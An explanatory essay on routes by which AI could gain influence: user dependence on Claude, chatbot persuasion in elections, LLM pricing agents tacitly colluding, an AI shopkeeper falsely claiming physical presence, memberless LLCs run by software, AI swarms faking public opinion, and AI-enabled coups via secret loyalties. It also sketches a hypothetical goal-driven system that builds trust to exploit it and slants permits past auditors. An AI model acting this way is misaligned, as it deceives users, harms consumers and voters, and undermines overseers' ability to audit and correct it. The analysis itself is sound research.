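An AI can influence people without persuading them, because they sometimes let it decide. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, but in only 0.3% of those where it agreed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had sorted medical images with a biased assistant went on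 making its errors even when they later worked alone.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Conversations rarely reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, using Claude to rate the transcripts.

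About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a user's delusion that the government was watching him. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because people who don't realise they have been misled will not mention it.

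About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software. Users usually invited this by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", accepting the answer and coming back for more. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

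Users rated these conversations higher than average. Companies often train models partly on what users like, so training could unintentionally encourage dependence. The problem also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the researchers do not know its cause. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders rarely see but also an interest in the results.

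Sharma and colleagues compare relying on a machine to trusting a doctor, which is usually sensible. Trusting a system with its own goal would carry a different risk, because the system would have a reason to encourage people's reliance. It could give excellent advice for years in order to use their trust on one important occasion, such as a referendum on its own legal status. The study found a wish to defer among users of a chatbot that has shown no such plan, so the system would not be the source of that wish. And if people deferred to many different systems, they could lose influence over their culture even if no system tried to take it.

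### From experiments to an election

Experiments remove most obstacles a persuader faces in ordinary life. Participants agree to take part, usually for money, and nobody argues for the other side at the same time. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure how much these conditions matter. In their first experiment, a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Five weeks later the effect was about 5 points. A video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well.

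They then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey and that the advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. That 1% was the lowest estimate they collected from 12 experts on campaigns and survey experiments. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote.

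An assistant that people already use every day would not have to advertise for conversations. Suppose 40 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and one wins by a single percentage point, or 400,000 votes. Half the voters use the same assistant, which favours the loser. Each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so:

change in margin = 2 × people who have the conversation × net share who switch

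We can estimate the share who switch as either the 5 points that remained after five weeks or 14% of that, which is 0.7 points. We can estimate the number of conversations by assuming that either a tenth or all of the assistant's 20 million users discuss the election with it.

| Conversations | Net share who switch | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.7% | 14,000 | 28,000 |
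| 2 million | 5% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 20 million | 0.7% | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| 20 million | 5% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Only the scenario in the last row would change the winner. If the election were decided by half a point, or 200,000 votes, the scenario in the second row would produce a tie and the one in the third would change the winner. A small average shift could therefore decide a very close election, but only if the assistant reached a large part of the electorate or kept most of the effect measured in surveys.

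The calculation rests on several generous assumptions. It counts a change of opinion about college fees as a change of vote, although people often have strong party loyalties. It also assumes that everyone who switches would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. If they would have stayed at home, the change in the margin is half as large. The experts' 14% was an estimate for video advertisements, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%. On the other hand, the calculation counts only one conversation per person, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

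It also assumes that no other assistant argues for the opposing candidate. Suppose the 20 million users were split 60 to 40 between two equally persuasive assistants that favoured different candidates. Their effects would partly cancel, leaving the net effect of 4 million conversations, and the change in the third row would fall from 280,000 votes to 56,000. News, friends and the campaigns would reduce it further. A system with its own goal would therefore have the most influence where one assistant dominated, or where several assistants ran on copies of the same model.

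Opinion polls would probably miss such a shift. Switching 140,000 votes out of 40 million changes a candidate's share by about a third of a point, while an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Auditors would do better to ask the assistant the same political questions thousands of times and check whether the answers favoured one side. This would work only if the assistant answered auditors the same way it answered other users.

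## Influence on markets and firms

An AI whose goal required more weather satellites could argue for public spending on them, or it could earn money and buy them. To earn and spend on its own behalf rather than as a firm's tool, it would need money or credit, a way to make contracts, and an income above its running costs.

### What an economic actor needs

Holding money was once the hardest condition for software to meet in order to do business independently, because banks open accounts for people and organisations. Cryptocurrency changed that, because anyone or anything with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. The law professor Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that software could therefore do business independently, without using a bank or depending financially on any person.

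Contracts are harder for a program to rely on than for a firm, because a program can't sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing. It could reduce the risk by making small purchases, paying only on delivery, or finding a person or company to sign for it. Each of these makes trade slower or gives someone else power over the program.

Income above running costs determines whether an AI can grow. Suppose an agent does bookkeeping for $6 an hour and pays $4 an hour for the computer it runs on, leaving $2 an hour. A data centre will rent it a second computer if it pays for 30 days in advance. This costs $2,880 (720 hours at $4), which the agent can save in 60 days. A copy of the agent running on the second computer then also earns $6 an hour. As long as there is enough work, the number of copies doubles every 60 days, and one agent becomes 64 in just under a year.

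But rival agents can copy themselves too, and they all have to cut their prices to find customers for the extra copies.

| Price per hour | Left after costs | Time to save for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $2.00 | 60 days |
| $5.00 | $1.00 | 120 days |
| $4.50 | $0.50 | 240 days |
| $4.10 | $0.10 | More than 3 years |
| $4.00 | Nothing | Never |

Expansion stops as the price approaches $4 an hour. Customers get cheap bookkeeping, human bookkeepers who can't live on that rate lose the work, and no agent accumulates anything.

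A single system that controlled every copy would do much better. Suppose customers would employ 1,000 copies at $6 an hour, and 500 more for each dollar off the price. The system's profit per hour is the number of copies multiplied by what each has left after costs:

- At $7, 500 × $3 = $1,500
- At $6, 1,000 × $2 = $2,000
- At $5, 1,500 × $1 = $1,500
- At $4, 2,000 × $0 = $0

The system would stop at 1,000 copies and collect a surplus of $2,000 an hour, or about $17.5 million a year, whereas competing systems would expand to 2,000 copies and collect no surplus. If the data centres had room for only 1,000 copies, competing agents would bid the rent up from $4 towards $6, and the owners of the computers would get the extra $2 instead.

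Competition would therefore restrain a machine with its own goals. If the shipping system spent half its surplus on weather stations while its rivals spent all of theirs on copies, it would grow more slowly. Once the price reached $4, it could not pay for even one station without losing money. To fund its own goal for years, it would need an advantage that its rivals couldn't match, such as lower costs, exclusive data or control of the supply.

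### Prices above the competitive level

The fall to $4 also depends on agents undercutting each other, and they may not. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two firms each let a language model set its prices. In every round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them how customers would respond to prices. Each agent wrote notes on its plans for the next round.

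The researchers set the agent's goal, telling it that its "TOP PRIORITY" was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. They did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars.

In the simplest version of the market, each unit costs 1 to make, and a firm's sales are:

units sold = 100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1)

A is e^((2 − own price) ÷ 0.25), B is the same expression with the rival's price, and the 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives the following profits per round:

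| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Undercutting a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, each firm makes about 50% more. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price makes about 7 more in the first round. But if its rival responds by cutting its price to the competitive level, both firms make about 11 less in every later round than if they had kept the monopoly price. A far-sighted seller that expects retaliation will therefore keep its price high.

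Using GPT-4, Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 rounds per run. The first set included repeated reminders not to undermine profitability, and the second included a note that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. With the first, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. Later tests with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

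The researchers then looked for a cause in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Less than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a price war, so the count alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also reran the simulations from an earlier point after replacing an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which is much better evidence that the warnings affected their decisions.

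The agents had only directed autonomy. Their users wanted profit, and keeping prices high was a sub-goal that served it. This can happen even when agent and user are aligned, because the harm falls on customers. Regulators can't easily prevent it by checking instructions, because neither set of instructions mentioned collusion and a small change in wording had a large effect on prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

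New competitors could still undo the effect. In the bookkeeping example, two agents that kept the price at $6 would soon face a third. High prices are more likely to last where few firms can enter, as on many air routes. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though this does not show that the tools have raised fares.

Other experiments suggest that AI agents could weaken competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which firms run by language models chose how much to produce of several goods. The researchers made the firms profit-seeking and gave them lasting memory but no way to communicate. The firms still divided the market, each specialising in different goods. The paper also cites work by Affonso (2026) on markets where AI agents shop for consumers. Platforms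 and sellers in these markets can learn, without any agreement, to exploit the same biases in the shopping agents, which harms consumers. If such behaviour spread, many systems that each followed their owner's instructions would together harm the economy without anyone planning it.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business involves much more than setting prices. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which the Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It could search the web, take notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was thus given its goal as clearly as the pricing agents were.

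Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that it sold goods below cost, handed out discounts, and at one point claimed to be standing by the vending machine in person. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price. The pricing agents had shown much more commercial discipline, but they worked only with numbers, while Claudius had to deal with people who asked for favours.

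Anthropic then used newer models, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and opened machines in New York and London. According to The Decoder, the business became profitable, though it still had legal difficulties and customers could manipulate it. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two*, a second-hand summary, gives revenue of $408.75 on one day and $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target for the third quarter. It also reports about 80% fewer discounts after Anthropic added a layer of AI management above the shopkeeper. Anthropic concludes that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

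These amounts are small, and revenue is not the same as surplus. A shop like this would meet the third condition only if its sales covered its stock, its deliveries and the computing Claude used. Even then, it would not be independent, because Anthropic owned the business and could replace the shopkeeper, as it did when better models came out.

### Truth Terminal

A chatbot called Truth Terminal attracted far more money without running a business. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher, launched it on the social network X in 2024. He had trained it on conversations between AI models that included a joke religion based on an obscene internet picture, and it posted about the religion constantly. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger created a crypto token named after the religion. The chatbot endorsed it, and within weeks the token's total market value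 reached several hundred million dollars.

Ayrey chose the training text, but the token was not his idea. The chatbot's enthusiasm for the religion came from training, so it is more like the goals that machines acquire without anyone intending them than like the goals of Claudius. But this enthusiasm is weak evidence of a goal, because a model can repeat its training text without trying to bring anything about. The stranger who made the token and the traders who bought it had ordinary financial motives.

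People held the keys to the chatbot's wallet, so it could not spend anything without their consent. Its influence came entirely from its audience. A system with its own goal could also use an audience to move prices, and might not need to own anything if its followers or keepers bought what it recommended.

### Companies run by software

AI systems cannot own property in their own name. Bayern (2016) acknowledges in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that they are not legal persons under current law. If the shipping system charters a vessel, the contract binds the company that runs the system. If the system fills a secret wallet with cryptocurrency, it controls the money but doesn't own it, and it has no legal remedy if someone steals the key.

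Bayern argues that existing law offers a way round this. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. Its members, who are its owners, can decide in an operating agreement how it will make decisions. His method has four steps:

1. Someone sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
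3. The founder transfers the program to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but its output now directs one. If the agreement requires the company to pay whoever the program names at noon each day, naming a supplier has the legal effect of a manager's order. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the perspective of Swiss law, Häusermann calls this de facto legal personhood. Bayern thinks it is possible in certain US states.

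The last step is the most vulnerable, because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has no members for too long. Bayern (2019) replies that keeping a member would change little. A contract could forbid that member to alter the agreement, or the company could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so would never act.

Critics doubt that courts would accept any of this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists their objections: his reading of the statutes goes too far beyond legal experience, judges will fear that robots could take over the world, and the law exists to promote human rights. Even if his reading is correct, judges could use their discretion to reject it, as the critics predict. He adds that states generally respect the internal rules of a company formed in another state, so one permissive state could be enough for such companies to operate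 elsewhere.

An AI might not need an empty LLC to gain influence over a business. If a company's directors always signed what the AI proposed, it would have as much practical influence over that company as over an empty LLC, but the directors could stop signing.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI, often to stop companies from blaming software for harm. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such legislation. The article listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but the legislation tracker FastDemocracy shows that the bill had become law in April.

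| State | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June |
| Tennessee | Became law in April |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 votes to 2, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Not passed by early November |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June |
| Kentucky | A legislator has requested a bill for 2027 |

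The sponsor of Oklahoma's stalled bill told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's bill comes from Thad Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee. He said in November that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote, and legislators had until mid-December to pass any, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* explains that Kentucky's proposal is meant to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by blaming an AI.

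Not all of these measures would stop Bayern's method. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in its statutes. But under his method the legal person is the LLC, and the program only directs it, so a court could find that the definition makes no difference. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* addresses the method more directly. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, and BeInCrypto reports that it would also prevent AI from serving as an officer, director or manager and from controlling property independently.

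Hoel and Aguirre (2026) write in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware, by contrast, is exploring an entity similar to a single-member LLC that an AI agent would run entirely. They warn that companies with no people in them could become a step towards broader rights for AI, at people's expense. If Delaware created such an entity and other states recognised it, those states' bans on AI personhood might have little effect on the businesses that AI agents ran within their borders.

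### A concentrated economy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks the attention to machines that escape control distracts from a danger that could arise even if AI stays under control. In the worst case he describes, human-level AI obeys its owners, who end up with most of the economy. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

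The process starts with rivalry between the United States and China. Governments need economic growth and fear falling behind, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also finance the companies, protect them from spies and restrict competition between them. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies can then buy their suppliers and many of their customers, a result Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

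Firms that stayed independent could still lose their profits through the hold-up problem. Suppose an insurer replaces clerks who earn $25 an hour with AI that costs $6, then closes its offices and redesigns its work around the new system. The supplier then raises the price to $20. Going back would require the insurer to rehire and retrain people, so it pays the higher price and loses most of its savings to the supplier. A rival supplier could prevent this by offering a lower price. Carvalho's scenario therefore requires the leading AI companies to act together, but the experiments by Fish and colleagues suggest that pricing agents might achieve much the same result without an agreement.

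Their economic power would then give the companies political power. They could pay for lobbying and persuasion, and could deny AI to firms or countries they disliked, much as a union withdraws labour in a strike. If machines replaced workers, governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed support. They would have to get the money from the AI companies, which could demand a say in how it was spent.

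Carvalho thinks democratic institutions would weaken even without such concentration. He argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared unrest, and that they had reason to pay for schools and hospitals because they needed healthy, educated workers. AI and robots could remove the need for workers, and surveillance and endless virtual entertainment could make revolt less likely. Elites would then have less reason to keep paying for public services or to respect the vote.

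The argument about concentration depends heavily on the cost of advanced AI. Carvalho contrasts xAI's Colossus supercomputer, whose chips alone cost $3-4 billion, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was supposedly trained for $5.58 million. If small organisations could run human-level AI on their own machines, no company could threaten to cut them off. He accepts that this would reduce the danger, but thinks platforms selling AI services could still dominate, as Google and Amazon did after the internet became cheap.

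Governments may also be less passive than Carvalho's scenario requires. He points out that the United States converted Henry Ford's car factories to make bombers during the Second World War. A state that could redirect an AI company in this way would not have to bargain with it over taxes. But this would only move power from the company's owners to whoever controlled the state, and Carvalho considers concentrated AI combined with authoritarian government even more dangerous.

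In Carvalho's account, power becomes concentrated through short-sighted, step-by-step adaptation. The owners don't need a master plan, and no machine has a goal of its own. But a machine that did have its own goal would benefit from such an economy. In a competitive market, the shipping system would have to win over or outbid thousands of firms to get its satellites. If three AI companies controlled energy, transport and public finance, it would only need to influence the few people who ran them, or be the system those people relied on.

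## Influence on governments and elections

A rich system could buy weather satellites, but it would still need governments to assign radio frequencies and let it put sensors in their waters. To influence such decisions, a system with its own goals could try to gain formal authority, effective authority or a means of outside pressure. Formal authority is an office or a legal power to decide, such as a minister's power to sign a contract. Effective authority belongs to those whose proposals officials approve, even if the law gives the decision to someone else. Outside pressure comes from voters, lobbyists and donors, who don't make the decision but can reward or punish those who do. Different institutions would obstruct each kind of influence.

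### An office for a machine

To gain formal authority, a system would need a law allowing machines to hold office, then an appointment or election victory, and courts that upheld its decisions. Albania seemed to come close in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named a chatbot called Diella as a minister. Diella had been answering questions on the government's online services portal, and Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

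The appointment had little legal substance. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decree on the new cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The Albanian Government's list of ministers mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot" and later told DW that there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

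IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. But the case exposes a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who maintain the software can be bribed and can change what it recommends.

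That November, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also dropped part of the original plan. The process would no longer be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. In the model described in Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI analyses risk and prepares documents, and Diella manages a virtual file on every business. Fourteen months after the appointment, Albania had moved from having a machine make decisions to having it prepare documents for the people who make them, though it can be just as influential in that role if nobody reads the documents closely.

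A machine could also gain political power through a candidate who promised to obey it. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a pledge to let a chatbot called VIC govern. Nover, in *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor*, reports that state rules kept him from registering the bot on its own. Miller would have been what StateScoop called its "meat avatar", cutting ribbons and signing whatever VIC decided. He got 327 of 11,036 votes. Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* notes that a British candidate who stood as "AI Steve" lost to the Greens in Brighton.

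Later projects gave the AI a smaller role. TRT World's *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits* describes a party that lost every seat it contested in two elections in 2025 and then announced an AI as leader. A doctoral student would be the nominal leader, and the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, but not its members' political positions. In Colombia, Gaitana IA appeared on the ballot in March 2026 and won fewer than 3,000 votes. In The Bogotá Post's *‘Gaitana IA’*, its co-founder said that people led the project. The software would have organised proposals from citizens, and two human candidates would have held the seats.

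Voters have therefore easily rejected every machine candidate so far. But these were fringe campaigns, and they don't show how a popular president would do with the same promise. Miller's campaign also revealed an obstacle outside constitutional law, which is that the AI's supplier can withdraw it. CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that OpenAI had shut down the tools of two AI candidates. A company that can do this to a candidate can also do it to a sitting mayor, who would then ultimately answer to the company.

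### Who really decides

Economists have studied effective authority in firms for decades. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), considered a boss who may overrule a subordinate but doesn't always know enough to do so. When the boss is uninformed and the subordinate has a sensible proposal, the boss does best to accept it, as long as their interests are close enough. We can adapt their model to an official and an AI system:

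share of cases the system decides = (1 − E) × e

E is the chance that the official knows enough about a case to judge it herself, and e is the chance that the system has a usable proposal. Suppose a benefits officer receives 60 files a day and needs 40 minutes to check one properly. She can check 12 in an eight-hour day, so E is 0.2. If the system has a proposal for every file, e is 1 and the system decides the other 80%. If her ministry then doubles her caseload to save money, the system decides 90%. This shift happens without a vote, and she keeps full legal power over every file.

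From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Clerks blamed lack of time and fear of their superiors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

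A low rate of overrides doesn't prove that the clerks obeyed blindly, because they may have agreed with most of the results. People also don't always defer to software. *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, describes a 2024 pilot in which ten North Carolina counties used software to check signatures on postal ballots. The software failed to match about 11% of signatures, and human reviewers approved most of those. The pilot did not affect whether any ballot counted. E was probably much higher in North Carolina than in Poland, because comparing two signatures takes a few seconds, while judging someone's job prospects takes an interview.

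Politicians also take advice from AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. There is no sign in either case that the AI had a purpose of its own. But the councillors in Porto Alegre kept their votes and had no reason to ask where the wording came from, which shows that a legislature can adopt an AI's text without knowing it.

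The shipping system could gain effective authority over the port authority in a similar way:

1. It offers to draft routine permits, and does it well.
2. The authority doesn't replace the staff who used to draft them, so fewer people can judge the drafts.
3. It also begins to summarise the evidence, which means that officials check its proposals against its own account of the facts.
4. In close cases, it starts to favour ships that carry its weather sensors.

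Ordinary software without a goal could complete the first three steps, and officials would lose just as much control over their decisions. A system with a goal would differ at the fourth step, where it would consistently use its position to pursue that goal.

Auditors are the main obstacle. If the system slants ten permits a month and auditors recheck a random fifth of all permits, the chance that all ten escape a check is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the auditors will probably see at least one. But they may not recognise it as slanted, since each decision could be defensible on its own. They would learn more by comparing hundreds of similar applications with and without sensors. If they gave that job to another copy of the same system, it might share the goal.

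### Votes and money

Some voters now ask a chatbot whom to support. Nearly 5% of voters had done so before the British local elections of May 2026, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask one before their parliamentary election of October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often.

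AI assistants differ in how often they recommend a party to voters. *Can AI decide how I vote?*, from the Catalan university UOC, reports a January 2026 test of five assistants with 1,220 queries. Every query asked for a party recommendation, for example for a voter worried about housing. ChatGPT gave one in 43% of cases and Grok in 36%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity refused more than 90% of the time. All five assistants recommended the Socialist party, PSOE, most often, and this held in all four languages. The result looks like a consistent lean, though it might only reflect the content of the assistants' sources.

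People can influence the assistants in turn. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on an election website so that the site would list the race. A system with its own goal might have the most influence in elections like this, where voters hear little from anyone else. The weather record depends more on the port authority, whose candidates few people could name, than on the presidency.

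Brazil's electoral court has banned AI providers from recommending or ranking candidates, even when users ask. The interim head of Israel's election committee, who reports the ban in Mint's *Israel’s election overseer on how to stop AI distorting votes*, wants companies to follow it everywhere. He also points out that experiments show chatbots have a "persuasive capacity", but not that their ordinary use has changed an election result. A ban would be much harder to enforce against an assistant that described one candidate's policies a little more warmly than against one that named a party to vote for.

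Money offers another route, and the American midterms of November 2026 give an idea of the price. Two groups funded largely by technology money fought over AI regulation, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results:

| Group | Position | Spent | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
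| Leading the Future | Lighter regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

The higher success rate in the bottom row is misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, so money evidently doesn't guarantee a result, but a profitable machine could afford to spend this much. The bookkeeping system that controlled all its own copies made a surplus of about $17.5 million a year, more than either side spent on that race.

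A machine would need a person or a company to make the donation, and American super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, have to disclose their donors. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports on a new one in New Hampshire that plans to use AI to promote third-party candidates who would take votes from Republicans and help Democrats win the Senate. This is an ordinary partisan aim, so it looks like directed autonomy, however much the AI decides. But donors and regulators could get used to software choosing which races to enter, and would then be less likely to notice if one group's choices stopped making sense for its stated cause.

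### Simulated public opinion

Politicians also respond to what they think the public wants, and a system with thousands of accounts could mislead them about it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe this danger in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, which made them easier to detect. In a swarm, each persona would have its own history, memory and style. The personas would join different communities, test arguments, keep the ones that worked and coordinate towards a shared objective with little human supervision.

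The method exploits people's sensible habit of treating it as some evidence for a view, or at least for its popularity, when ten people with nothing in common reach it separately. Ten opinions written by one program are evidence of neither. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a satellite tax in a forum, with 600 against it and 400 in favour. After 300 personas join the supporters, 700 of the 1,300 participants, or 54%, seem to want the tax, although no real participant has changed their mind. Some may then do so, or stop speaking up.

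There is good evidence that the individual parts of such a swarm work. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers admitted that they had secretly run AI accounts under invented identities in a Reddit debating forum, where users had argued with the accounts for months. Conversations with AI can shift opinions, at least for a while. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) adds that autonomous agents could make deceptive campaigns much cheaper.

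The evidence for an effect on votes is much weaker. The *Science* paper is a warning and does not measure any such effect. The best study of an earlier campaign, by Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications* (2023), examined the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter before the 2016 American election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of these users were already firm Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. People ran those accounts, and the posts mostly reached users who already agreed with them. A swarm that entered other communities might be more effective, but nobody has shown that it would be.

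Officials might be easier to fool than voters. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them supporting repeal, and a 19-year-old student had used simple software to send more than 7 million opposing it. The commission repealed the rules as planned, so the fake comments may have cancelled out or gone unread. Officials who want to know what people think would do better to survey a random sample, because a swarm of fake commenters can't add itself to the sample.

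### Obedient machines in the hands of a few

A politician or a company head with an obedient AI could use every method described so far. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case, a coup. They argue that anyone who seizes power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

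Refusals can protect against a coup even when each participant is unlikely to refuse. As a rough calculation, suppose a coup needs 200 people, and each has only a 2% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 go along is 0.98 to the power of 200, which is less than 2%. If obedient AI replaces 180 of them, the chance that the other 20 all go along is 67%. The true figures would be less extreme because soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions aren't independent. Copies of one AI model would be even more alike than soldiers, and would probably all refuse or all obey.

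Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier. A head of state or company could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to the institution. Someone with access to training could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might then build into its successors. Or a few people could have exclusive use of far better AI than anyone else has, for planning, weapons or cyberattacks. Those seizing power would not have to use force at first. An elected leader could instead use AI to weaken courts and opponents gradually.

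Present systems can't do most of this. AI would have to replace soldiers and officials on a large scale before their refusal to obey stopped mattering, and legislatures would have years to set conditions. But the argument requires fewer assumptions about machines than the fear of an AI with its own goals does. It doesn't depend on whether a rational agent can change its final goal or whether intelligence leads to ethics. It requires only that the machine do as it is told, which is what its developers are trying to achieve, and that some people would want to seize power, which history gives little reason to doubt.

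### Telling the two apart

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* sorts possible futures by Aristotle's types of government, according to how many rule and for whose benefit. The rule of one covers both a dominant AI and "the organization controlling it", and Inoue says it becomes a tyranny if alignment fails. But successful alignment would also produce a tyranny if the AI were perfectly aligned with a dictator.

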